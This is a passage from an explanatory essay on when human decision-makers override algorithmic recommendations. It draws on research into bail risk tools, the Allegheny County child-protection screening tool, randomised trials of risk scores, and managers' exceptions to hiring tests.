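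Some anecdotal evidence supports this. Albright cites reporting that New York judges routinely told their courts they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a defendant whose low bail did not match the risk assessment later committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal over the bail.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more often without making their decisions more accurate.

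The Kentucky results rule out the idea that recommendations work only by giving judges new information, but they don't prove that judges follow them to avoid blame. Some judges may have accepted that the legislature was entitled to set a standard. The reason matters when designing such a system, because judges who follow recommendations to avoid blame will also follow bad ones.

### How long the effect lasted

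Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which used data on more than one million criminal cases, found that the change in Kentucky faded as judges gradually returned to their old habits. According to figures from her study reported by The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016.

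The release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 percent, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. That is a smaller rise than the change in bail-setting might suggest, probably in part because some defendants who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. The rate could have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. But the median judge waived money bail for only 37 percent of these defendants, and so overrode the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

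Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, fewer people were jailed with no increase in crime. Kentucky jailed slightly fewer people but had somewhat more misconduct. A state could make the same tradeoff without an algorithm by asking judges to be more lenient.

Habit may not be the only reason the effect faded. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that later changes in the law gave judges more freedom to ignore recommendations, and that nobody oversaw how judges used them. Overriding a recommendation was also easy from the start, since it took only a few words on the telephone.

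Judges also ignored recommendations to release moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black, according to a 2019 finding described in Criminal Legal News, apparently from Albright's earlier paper *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. The magazine quotes Stevenson's interpretation that judges read "moderate" as close to low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black defendants. A rule that treats two people identically can therefore produce different outcomes if officials choose when to apply it. This may help explain why Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities.

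### A randomised trial and a missing recommendation

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that scores defendants on nine factors, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received the tool's report in randomly selected cases. Cases with and without the report should otherwise have been alike, so the researchers did not have to rely on comparing periods before and after a law took effect. Providing the report made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards.

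Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that these tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Albright's estimate is less of an exception than it sounds, because an increase of 30 to 40 percent from a base of 16 percent changes about five or six decisions in every hundred near the threshold.

Recommendations may matter more in other settings. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to help its officers decide whom to detain. Albright describes research by David Hausman, of Berkeley's law school, which found that release rates fell by 50 percent when ICE stopped the tool from recommending release. However, ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the data how much of the fall came from removing the recommendation.

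An agency that stops its tool from recommending release has changed its policy, even if its officers can still release people. Kentucky's legislators made the same kind of choice in favor of leniency, but they did it through a public law. An agency can change a tool's settings with much less notice, and outsiders may find out only when the detention figures change.

### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

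None of this shows whether judges were right to override the recommendations. Angelova and colleagues developed a way to test that, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in the mid-Atlantic city they studied.

A pretrial officer there can recommend a different outcome from the algorithm's with a supervisor's approval. Officers did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. The judge then decides, and may depart from the algorithm for any reason. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 percent of recommendations overall.

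A judge may override because she wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers did. She may also think that the algorithm has misjudged who is risky. Only her judgment of who is risky tests her skill at prediction, so the researchers hold the number of releases fixed. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800. The comparison then has four steps:

1. Count the misconduct among the 800 people she released. If 136 of them missed court or were arrested again, her misconduct rate is 17 percent.
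2. Rank all 1,000 defendants by the algorithm's score and take the 800 with the lowest scores. These are the people the algorithm would have released at her release rate.
3. Estimate the misconduct rate for those 800 people if all of them had gone free. Suppose it is 14 percent.
4. Subtract the algorithm's rate from hers. In this example, her departures from the algorithm's ranking added three percentage points of misconduct.

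Step 3 is difficult because the judge jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released, so no one knows how they would have behaved if released. The researchers estimate this from her colleagues' records. Judges who work similar shifts get their cases more or less by chance, so their low-scoring defendants should be equally risky on average. Some judges release nearly all of these defendants, so their records approximate what would happen if everyone in the group were released.

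For the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. They fit a straight line through the points and use it to estimate that 13.8 percent would commit misconduct if all of these defendants were released. They repeat the procedure at other score cut-offs so that they have an estimate to compare with each judge's results at that judge's release rate.

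Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025, *Review of Economic Studies*) found that the judges did worse than the algorithm on average. The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges had a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm would have had, and the other 10 percent had a lower one. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random.

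Most of these judges therefore fell below the previous section's break-even point, where half of all overrides correct an error. The city could have prevented about 300 pretrial offences a year by letting the algorithm choose whom to release, without changing the judges' release rates.

It could also have released everyone. The researchers estimate that the misconduct rate would then have been 14.7 percent, compared with 15.9 percent among the people judges did release. Since judges released 83 percent of defendants, the rate among the people they jailed would have been only about 9 percent. That number is very uncertain, because a one-point error in the 14.7 percent estimate would change it by about six points. If it is roughly right, the people judges jailed were less likely, on average, to commit misconduct than the people they released.

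The estimate that nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than chance has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 40 percent to nearly all. The 90 percent estimate is more precise, with a standard error of six points, and it barely changed when the researchers used a different method of extrapolation.

A better algorithm would have improved on the city's points system only slightly. When the researchers replaced that system with the kind of machine-learning model that Kleinberg and colleagues used, misconduct fell by a further 0.4 percentage points on average, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95 percent. The points system, which is simple enough for a judge to check by hand, already provided most of the available gain.

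Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are more cautious about such comparisons. They find mixed results in the research, because experiments leave out much of what real judges know, while studies of court records must estimate outcomes that nobody observed. Angelova and colleagues' results also come from one city, where judges worked quickly from a short report.

### What the best judges knew

The results for individual judges were too imprecise to show which ones beat the algorithm, so the researchers separated the judges who were at least 90 percent likely to have done worse than the algorithm from all the others. Compared with the algorithm, the first group raised misconduct by 3.5 points on average, while the others cut it by 1.5 points.

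The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. They also gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm uses. The difference between them came from information the algorithm does not have.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's financial resources when deciding on money bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to race. Court records also showed that the weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted much. They were more likely to release people for whom the pretrial officer had noted a warning, such as a threat to others, although those warnings did predict misconduct. Meehl's worry about false "broken legs" applies to the weaker judges, since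 they departed from the formula because of facts that predicted little.

The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Sometimes a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by another judge. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rates for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rates did not change significantly. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift, which suggests that the judges had been alarmed and had not learned anything lasting about risk.

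The groups also set different conditions for defendants with the same score. The weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail. The better judges were 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, part of the better judges' success may come from helping defendants rather than from predicting which ones were risky. An algorithm that chooses only between release and detention would not reproduce that benefit.

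Past performance was a better guide than background for a court trying to identify its better judges. A judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases did about 0.7 points worse in the second half. Years of experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree made no significant difference, but former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the better group.

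Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to focus on the facts that the best judges use, telling them more about the people who went on to commit misconduct, and adding some of those facts to the algorithm. These changes are more practical than removing individual judges' power to override, because the estimates for each judge are too noisy to justify that.

### Rearrest is a flawed measure

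All of these comparisons depend on what the court counts as misconduct. An arrest shows that the police acted, not that the person committed a crime. Suppose 20 percent of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and the police catch half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. Recorded rearrest rates will be 10 and 5 percent, and an algorithm trained on them will rate people from the first, more heavily policed neighbourhood as twice as dangerous. A judge who disagreed with the algorithm for this reason would look unskilled when measured by rearrest data, even if she were right.

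A risk score can partly track race even when the model leaves race out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white defendants, so a score that uses age also reflects race to some extent. Leaving information out can also do harm. For example, a tool that ignores sex can overestimate the risk that women will reoffend.

Angelova and colleagues' results hold up fairly well against this objection. The researchers found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend much less on where police patrol, and when they counted only arrests for violent crimes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm in each group.

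They also tested whether judges were giving up accuracy to be fairer. For about a third of judges, the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct was smaller than the algorithm's. These tended to be the more accurate judges, so there is little sign that the others were trading accuracy for fairness. But the test measures potential for misconduct partly through arrests, so it is still partly subject to the problem it is meant to address.

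A missed court date is also an imperfect measure, because a defendant who flees the state and one who could not get a morning off work both count as failures to appear. A text message might be enough to bring the second to court, but a judge cannot tell from a risk score which kind of failure to expect.

### What a prediction leaves out

Judges may have aims other than preventing misconduct. In sentencing, they can consider deterrence and what an offender deserves, so a judge who departs from a risk score may be doing her job properly. This justification for departing is weaker for bail. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows judges to consider only facts about a defendant that bear on the risk of misconduct. A judge who jails someone for refusing to admit guilt is breaking that rule.

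The harm that jail does to the defendant is a more serious omission. A single parent who would lose her job if jailed can get the same score of 5 as someone with savings and no dependants. The score also can't determine how much risk justifies jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate leaves that question out by design, so the results support using the algorithm to rank defendants but not to decide how many to detain.

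Defendants also get no hearing when bail is set by prediction alone, but they barely got one from the judges in this city. The judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing began. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions.

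## Child-protection hotlines that default to an investigation

The defaults at Allegheny County's child-protection hotline take effect unless staff change them, whereas a bail judge who sees a recommendation still has to make the decision. Researchers have studied the hotline's software, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, since the county introduced it in August 2016. Their work shows how staff treat a default when a needless investigation can be traumatic and a missed one can leave a child in danger.

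### From the call to the decision

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate any report that alleges abuse as the state defines it, whatever the tool predicts. The county can choose whether to investigate other reports, most of which allege neglect. It has this choice for 85 percent of all reports, according to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*.

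When a neglect report comes in, a hotline worker records the allegation, identifies everyone in the household and checks their names against a county database. The database holds records from child protection, the courts, the jail and other public services. The worker then runs the tool, which scores every child in the home but displays only the highest score.

The scores from 1 to 20 are ranks, not probabilities. The tool orders children by their predicted chance of removal from home, and each score covers roughly a twentieth of them. For a similar tool in Colorado, *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a chance of removal below 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at a score of 15, and 48 percent at a score of 20.

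What the worker sees next depends on the score and the children's ages. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gave these as its current rules in April 2024:

| Highest score | Children in the household | What the worker sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without a number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", without a number | Do not investigate |
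| Any other combination | | The score | None |

The county added the low-risk default in November 2018, after the high-risk one. It first applied to households with scores below 10 and no child under 12, which accounted for only about 4 percent of reports. The county adopted the present limits in October 2019.

A worker who wants to dismiss a high-risk report needs a supervisor's explicit approval. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that investigating a low-risk report needs no such approval, although the county's paper describes both kinds of change to the default as overrides by supervisors. If Rittenhouse and colleagues are right, the county has made it harder to dismiss a high-risk report than to investigate a low-risk one. That makes sense if leaving a child in danger is worse than investigating a family unnecessarily.

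The report then goes to an investigator in a regional office, who visits the home and has 60 days to reach a conclusion. The investigator can close the matter, open a case to provide the family with services, or seek a court order to remove a child. Investigators never see the score. If they knew a family had scored 19, they might look harder for grounds to remove a child, and the prediction would help cause the outcome it predicts. Hiding the score also gives researchers an assessment of each family that the score has not directly influenced.

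Hotline workers rarely learn what happened to the families, except when a child died or nearly died, when they may hear that they should have investigated. They therefore get almost none of the feedback they need to learn when to distrust the tool. What they do get concerns only the worst false negatives, not the overrides that spared a safe family a visit.

### How often staff override the default

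The county's 39 percent override rate covers the "investigate" defaults from December 2016 to November 2018. Other researchers found lower rates. Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues reported in a 2018 study, which the county's paper summarises, that supervisors overrode about a quarter of these defaults. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff dismissed 34 percent of the reports that the screen marked for investigation between August 2016 and December 2017.

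The three figures cover different months. Chouldechova and colleagues published in 2018, so they probably had data only from the tool's early period. Staff may have overridden the tool more often as they got used to it.

The researchers and the county also counted different reports. For its first four months, the tool produced a score only if the county already had a record of a child on the report. The county's count starts the day after it lifted that restriction, when the tool began to score many more families with infants. De-Arteaga and colleagues included the early months but left out families who were already under investigation. A monthly override rate for one fixed group of reports would show whether staff had become more willing to override the tool.

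The 61 percent rate at which staff followed the default also overstates the tool's influence, because staff would have investigated many of those families anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, before the county introduced the tool, staff investigated 58 percent of the reports it would have marked for investigation. Afterward, they investigated 71 percent of such reports, so the score and the default together may have added about 13 percentage points.

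Over the same period, staff continued to investigate around 45 percent of all reports, probably because the county had a limited number of investigators. More visits to high-scoring families therefore meant fewer visits to others. When capacity is fixed, a supervisor who cancels one investigation frees an investigator for another family, so whether the override was right depends partly on how much that family needed the visit.

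None of these studies followed the families whose investigations supervisors cancelled and compared them with similar families who got a visit. Hospital records could help with such a comparison, since hospitals treat injured children whether or not the county has investigated the parents.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

A software fault let researchers see what staff do when the tool is wrong. During the first months of use, some database queries returned zero instead of a family's actual history, so a parent with several earlier contacts with public services could look like someone with none. Most displayed scores were still equal or close to the correct ones, but some were far off, and in some cases the error switched the default on or off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. They point out that showing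 staff wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical.

Staff were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. The investigators' findings suggest that this was good judgment. Investigators, who had not seen the displayed or corrected scores, accepted more than half of the underscored families for services, compared with 15 percent of the other families they visited in that range.

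Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all the reports that the tool marked for investigation. They were rightly more doubtful about the reports it marked by mistake, but they still investigated 57 percent of them, even though a properly working tool would not have made investigation the default in those cases.

The staff could correct the tool because they could open the records that the fault had kept out of its calculations. They had also done the job for years without a score, so they knew how to read those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. The tool did not list the facts behind each score. Such a list might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded staff that they did not need to check the records themselves.

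This is encouraging evidence against automation bias, but the test was unusual because the researchers measured staff mainly against the score a working algorithm would have given. They showed that trained people with good records can catch a broken algorithm, which is easier than improving on one that works.

The default itself may have had little effect on whether staff investigated. When the fault left a report without the "investigate" default it should have had, staff investigated about as often as they did for reports with the default, even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that staff were responding to the family's history and would have investigated without the default. However, large errors were uncommon, and the families they affected may have had especially obvious warning signs.

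### Two comparisons of the racial gap

About half of the neglect reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, though only about 13 percent of the county's people are Black. Critics feared that an algorithm trained on past decisions would worsen this imbalance. Oregon stopped using a child-protection algorithm after such concerns, and California abandoned plans for one partly because of them.

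Two studies of racial disparity and the Allegheny tool made different comparisons, so their findings can both be true. Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared hotline workers who had the tool with a hypothetical system in which the algorithm decided alone, and found that the workers reduced the disparity in the algorithm's decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with workers before it existed, and found that the algorithm reduced the disparity in the workers' decisions.

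Both can be right. Suppose staff alone investigate reports about Black children 10 percentage points more often than reports about white children, the algorithm alone would produce a 15-point gap, and staff using the algorithm produce a 7-point gap. Staff have then reduced the algorithm's gap by 8 points, and the algorithm has reduced the staff's gap by 3 points. A county considering whether to abolish overrides should look at the 8-point reduction, while a county considering whether to adopt the tool should look at the 3-point reduction.

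Rittenhouse and colleagues studied almost 80,000 neglect reports made between January 2010 and September 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. Afterward, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. Some of the original gap reflected differences in risk scores, allegations, children's ages and who made the report. Adjusted for these differences, the original gap was 6.4 points, and it narrowed by 3.1 points, or 48 percent.

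The researchers found that the gap shrank most among reports that scored 18 to 20, from about 9 points to about 3. These are mostly the reports that default to an investigation, so the researchers credit the default with much of the improvement. The published paper reports a 65 percent fall in the gap for the highest-risk reports, down from 83 percent in a draft that the county quoted in 2024.

The racial gap in children's removal from home also narrowed, by 1.7 percentage points, or about 48 percent. The researchers estimated this by using abuse reports as a comparison group, because the county must investigate all of them and the tool cannot affect that decision. This estimate is less certain than those for investigations because it is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level.

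The default and the score both took effect in 2016, so comparing the years before and after cannot separate their effects as cleanly as Albright separated those of recommendations and predictions in Kentucky. The overall gap in investigations fell sharply that year and then widened again, though the reduction lasted among high-scoring reports. This is consistent with a default having a more lasting effect than a score, but does not prove it.

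Two of the three researchers have a stake in the result. Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data analytics consultancy. They disclose this in the article, which appeared in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*. Their findings are broadly consistent with those of Stanford researchers whom the county hired as independent evaluators, but someone with no ties to the county should repeat the analysis.

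### Missed children and needless visits

Narrowing the racial gap could harm children if staff did it by ignoring Black children in danger or investigating safe white families. In their first evaluation, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarised in 2019, Stanford researchers found that the gap in opened cases narrowed because staff investigated Black children slightly less often and investigators found more white children who needed help.

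Rittenhouse and colleagues looked for harm by counting errors before and after the tool came into use. They counted a dismissed report as a false negative if a child named in it entered foster care within six months. They measured false positives in two ways, because a visit can help a family even when no child enters foster care. The figures appear to be shares of all neglect reports, so they can't be compared with the error rates in the opening section, which are calculated separately among safe or endangered children.

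| Share of neglect reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, but a child entered foster care within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, but no child entered foster care within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, but no allegation substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

All three kinds of error became less common for both groups. Among abuse reports, both kinds of false positive became more common over the same period, so a general change in investigators' behaviour does not explain the improvement.

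Among reports scoring 18 to 20, staff missed fewer children but carried out more investigations that did not lead to foster care. A default to investigate would have that effect even if staff picked the extra families at random, because any extra investigation might reach a child who would otherwise be missed or might turn out to be unnecessary. The results for lower scores are better evidence of good targeting, because staff carried out fewer investigations that did not lead to foster care and missed no more children than before.

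The Stanford evaluators reached similar but more cautious conclusions. In their first evaluation, investigators were more likely than before to find that a family needed help. But children whose reports staff had dismissed were no less likely to be reported again within two months, and those aged four to six were slightly more likely to be. The county had stopped requiring preliminary home visits for that age group when it introduced the tool, so the tool may not have caused the increase.

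*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), their second evaluation, compared a later version of the tool with the 19 months before the county had any such tool. The chance of an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, almost entirely because staff investigated more high-risk reports that default to an investigation. After an investigation, the chance that a child would leave home within 180 days fell by 2.7 points. It also fell by 1.5 points after abuse reports, which the tool does not affect, so other changes probably explain part of the 2.7-point fall.

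Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also found that the share of families investigators accepted for services fell by 8 points, again among abuse reports. They warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of the policy changes that came with it, or say what would have happened without COVID-19.

### Randomised trials of a score

Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing similar families in the same months. Researchers have run at least three in child protection. Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested a risk score at one Colorado agency and estimated that it cut the time staff spent on each report by about 5 percent. The trial lacked the statistical power to show whether children were safer, partly because COVID-19 disrupted it. Trials in a large Colorado county and in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, give more evidence about how children fared. Both tested a score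 that staff could use as they liked, not a default decision.

In the large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which new reports to investigate. For a random half of households, the team could see a 1-to-20 score from a tool like Allegheny's. Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. The teams did not have to look at the score, but they recorded it in at least 73 percent of cases where it was available.

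The researchers measured outcomes using hospital records, which do not depend on the child-protection agency's decisions. According to the February 2026 version of their paper, children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.068), so the result falls just short of the usual 5 percent standard.

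An index that combined injuries with five other warning signs, such as avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six signs before the trial, but not how to combine them. However, they got similar results with several other ways of combining them, and all six signs moved in the same direction.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families or simply picking those with high scores. With or without the tool, they investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones. Because the score summarised a family's history, the teams seem to have spent less effort reconstructing the past and more asking what had changed. Notes from their meetings support this explanation, which also fits the finding that the benefits were greatest in complicated cases.

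The score left out the crucial allegation that had prompted the report. A child with no history might score 1 even when the caller describes sexual abuse, which state law requires to be investigated. A child with a long history might score 20 even when the new complaint is not about abuse or neglect. Meehl's "broken legs" are supposed to be rare, but in every case these teams had a fact missing from the score that might justify an override. By contrast, most of the bail judges in the previous section used their extra information badly.

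A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that a child needs another visit. The agency had already investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the past year, so another investigation of them might have added little.

Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if high scores had forced an investigation. They concluded that teams with the score probably protected children better and treated groups more fairly than such a rule would have. This is the most direct evidence on defaults from either trial, but it comes from a calculation rather than an experiment. The rule they modeled was also mandatory, while Allegheny's supervisors can override theirs.

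The findings on race are weaker. Teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children when they didn't have the score, but at a similar rate when they did. However, the trial included only 170 Black children. The estimated reductions in health gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were large but not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper called them highly significant, an error the researchers traced to a software command. Vaithianathan's team also built this tool, and the trial is part of a research programme that she and Putnam-Hornstein lead.

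The Northampton trial covered 4,752 reports over 14 months. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, saw a risk score beside the usual records for randomly chosen cases. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found that the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

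Staff in Northampton therefore responded to high scores by doing more for those children, while staff in Colorado did not. More foster care is not a benefit in itself, since removal can harm a child who could have stayed safely at home. The fall in later reports is better evidence that the extra intervention helped, although a child who has moved away from home may also be less likely to appear in a new report about that home.

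The trials provide good evidence for giving staff a score, but much weaker evidence for defaulting to an investigation. Only Allegheny has used such a default, and the research there was not randomised. A county could test one by applying the default to half of its high-scoring reports and giving staff only the score for the other half, with the same rules for supervisors, and then comparing hospital admissions.

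### Removal from home as the thing to predict

The tool predicts whether caseworkers and judges will place a child in foster care, which is different from predicting whether the child will be harmed. If officials removed Black or poor children too readily, a model trained on their decisions will rate similar children as high risk. A family that nobody investigates is unlikely to lose a child to foster care, however badly the parents behave.

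The county replies that the alternatives are worse. The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. A judge's order at least requires evidence of serious danger.

The Colorado hospital records support the choice to some extent. Among children whose teams could not see the score, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds researchers associate with maltreatment. The pattern held across the main racial, income and sex groups. This counters the criticism that the score measures only officials' habits. But the records do not show whether the families with the highest scores would benefit most from an investigation, which is what hotline staff most need to know.

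The same weakness affects some of the evidence in the tool's favour. Rittenhouse and colleagues define a false negative as a child whose case was dismissed but who later entered foster care. They accept that officials sometimes remove children wrongly, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens, so the comparison over time should still be fair.

### Records that mostly describe poor families

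The county's database covers people who have used public services or been in trouble with the law. It records parents who get drug treatment at a public clinic but may have no record of those who pay for private treatment. A poorer family can therefore score higher than a richer one that behaves the same way. Parents may also hesitate to ask for help if they think it will count against them.

Defenders point out that staff could look up the same records before the tool existed, and that poverty is linked to maltreatment, so some difference in scores may reflect real risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that, among reports that should have defaulted to an investigation, staff were no more likely to investigate families from poorer neighbourhoods. That finding covers only families who already had high scores, so it cannot show whether too many poor families got high scores in the first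 place.

Grimon and Mills estimate that an algorithm deciding alone would have put Hispanic and low-income children under more surveillance than the teams did, which gives the critics some support. This is a reason to keep the override even if staff rarely use it.

People affected by these tools have been largely hostile to them. In 2022, Logan Stapleton and colleagues held discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and managers of non-profit agencies. Many saw such tools as extending a system that punishes families, and some said the money would do more good if it went directly to families. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replies that several of the concerns do not appear justified, and that participants had not seen the research on racial gaps. Its reply does not address the suggestion to give families the money, or the participants' request for a say in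 how agencies use the tools.

### Staff who felt they should agree

In a 2022 study, Anna Kawakami and colleagues watched and interviewed hotline workers. Some workers felt pressure to follow the tool or did not want the extra work of disagreeing with it. They did not know which facts it used or how much each one counted, and a few tried to find out by running it again with slightly different details. They also thought managers gave little weight to their comments on the tool.

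The county cites the override figures and the response to the faulty scores as evidence that staff use the tool cautiously. Both accounts can be accurate. Supervisors who override 39 percent of defaults are plainly not obeying the software, but the figure leaves out cases where a worker doubted the default and decided it was not worth asking for approval.

Colorado's arrangements made such pressure less likely. The teams chose whether to consult the score and faced no penalty for ignoring it. Their decisions had to be unanimous, so nobody had to answer alone for departing from the score. The supervisors Grimon and Mills spoke to at the end of the trial also correctly recalled that the score described a family's history and not every kind of risk.

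Allegheny County says it plans to train new staff in how the tool works and to give workers feedback on which kinds of override improve or weaken their decisions. To give that feedback, it will first have to find out what happened to the children in cases where staff overrode the tool.

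## Hiring tests and loan approvals

Employers and lenders can check whether their overrides were right more easily than courts or child-protection agencies can, because they eventually see whether a new employee stays or a borrower repays. They learn much less about the people they turn away.

### Managers who hire against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that used the same online test to fill low-skilled service jobs. The work resembled data entry, call-centre work or marking standardised tests, and each person did one main task alone. Applicants answered questions about their computer skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour at work. The testing company's algorithm used the answers that had best predicted earlier workers' performance. It rated 48 percent of applicants green (high potential), 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red.

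The firms encouraged their human-resources managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred, so the ratings were recommendations rather than default decisions.

Turnover was expensive for these firms because they paid to train workers for the first several weeks, and half of those who left did so within about 99 days. Hoffman and colleagues therefore judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Locations adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare hiring with and without it. They found that people hired with the test stayed about 25 percent longer and were 7.5 percentage points more likely to last a year.

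The researchers then counted exceptions. A manager makes an exception when she hires an applicant over a higher-rated one who was available in the same month. Suppose she has 10 green, five yellow and five red applicants for four jobs, and hires two greens, one yellow and one red. The yellow hire passes over eight greens, and the red hire passes over eight greens and four yellows, for a total of 20 exceptions. If she had hired four reds, each would have passed over 15 higher-rated applicants, for a maximum of 60. Her exception rate is 20 out of 60, or 33 percent. Dividing by the maximum makes it easier to compare managers with different applicants and numbers of jobs.

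The exception rate, a measure of how often managers overrode the test, averaged 22 percent across 445 managers and 91,000 hires made after testing began. When a manager's rate was one standard deviation higher, or about 10 percentage points, her hires stayed in the job about 6 percent less time. Testing lengthened stays by about 26 percent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 percent at those where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

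Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired worse workers, which suggests that the exceptions often came from bias or from errors such as overconfidence. If managers had made most exceptions because they knew things the test did not, those who made more should have hired better workers.

Another possible explanation is that the data recorded hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green had declined would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs filled, where this error is less likely.

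The green applicants might also have been unusually weak that month. To test this, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. When a red was hired first, passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer than the red, and passed-over yellows about 12 percent longer. This comparison provides some of the missing outcomes, but only for people the firm eventually hired.

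In the six firms that had figures for output per hour, covering 62,427 workers, managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people. This suggests that they were not choosing faster workers who would leave sooner.

Exceptions were not assigned at random, so differences between managers that the researchers could not measure may still explain part of the result. The result also comes from simple jobs done alone. These managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting exceptions, giving managers more feedback or tying their pay more closely to results. They warn that limits could demoralise managers and would hold back those who have useful information.

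Following recommendations more closely helps only when the recommendations are good. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites a 2025 paper by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, *No Thoughts Just AI*, in which biased recommendations from language models changed people's hiring decisions. An employer that restricts exceptions needs to check the test for bias, because its managers will correct fewer of the test's mistakes.

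### Approve, refuse or refer

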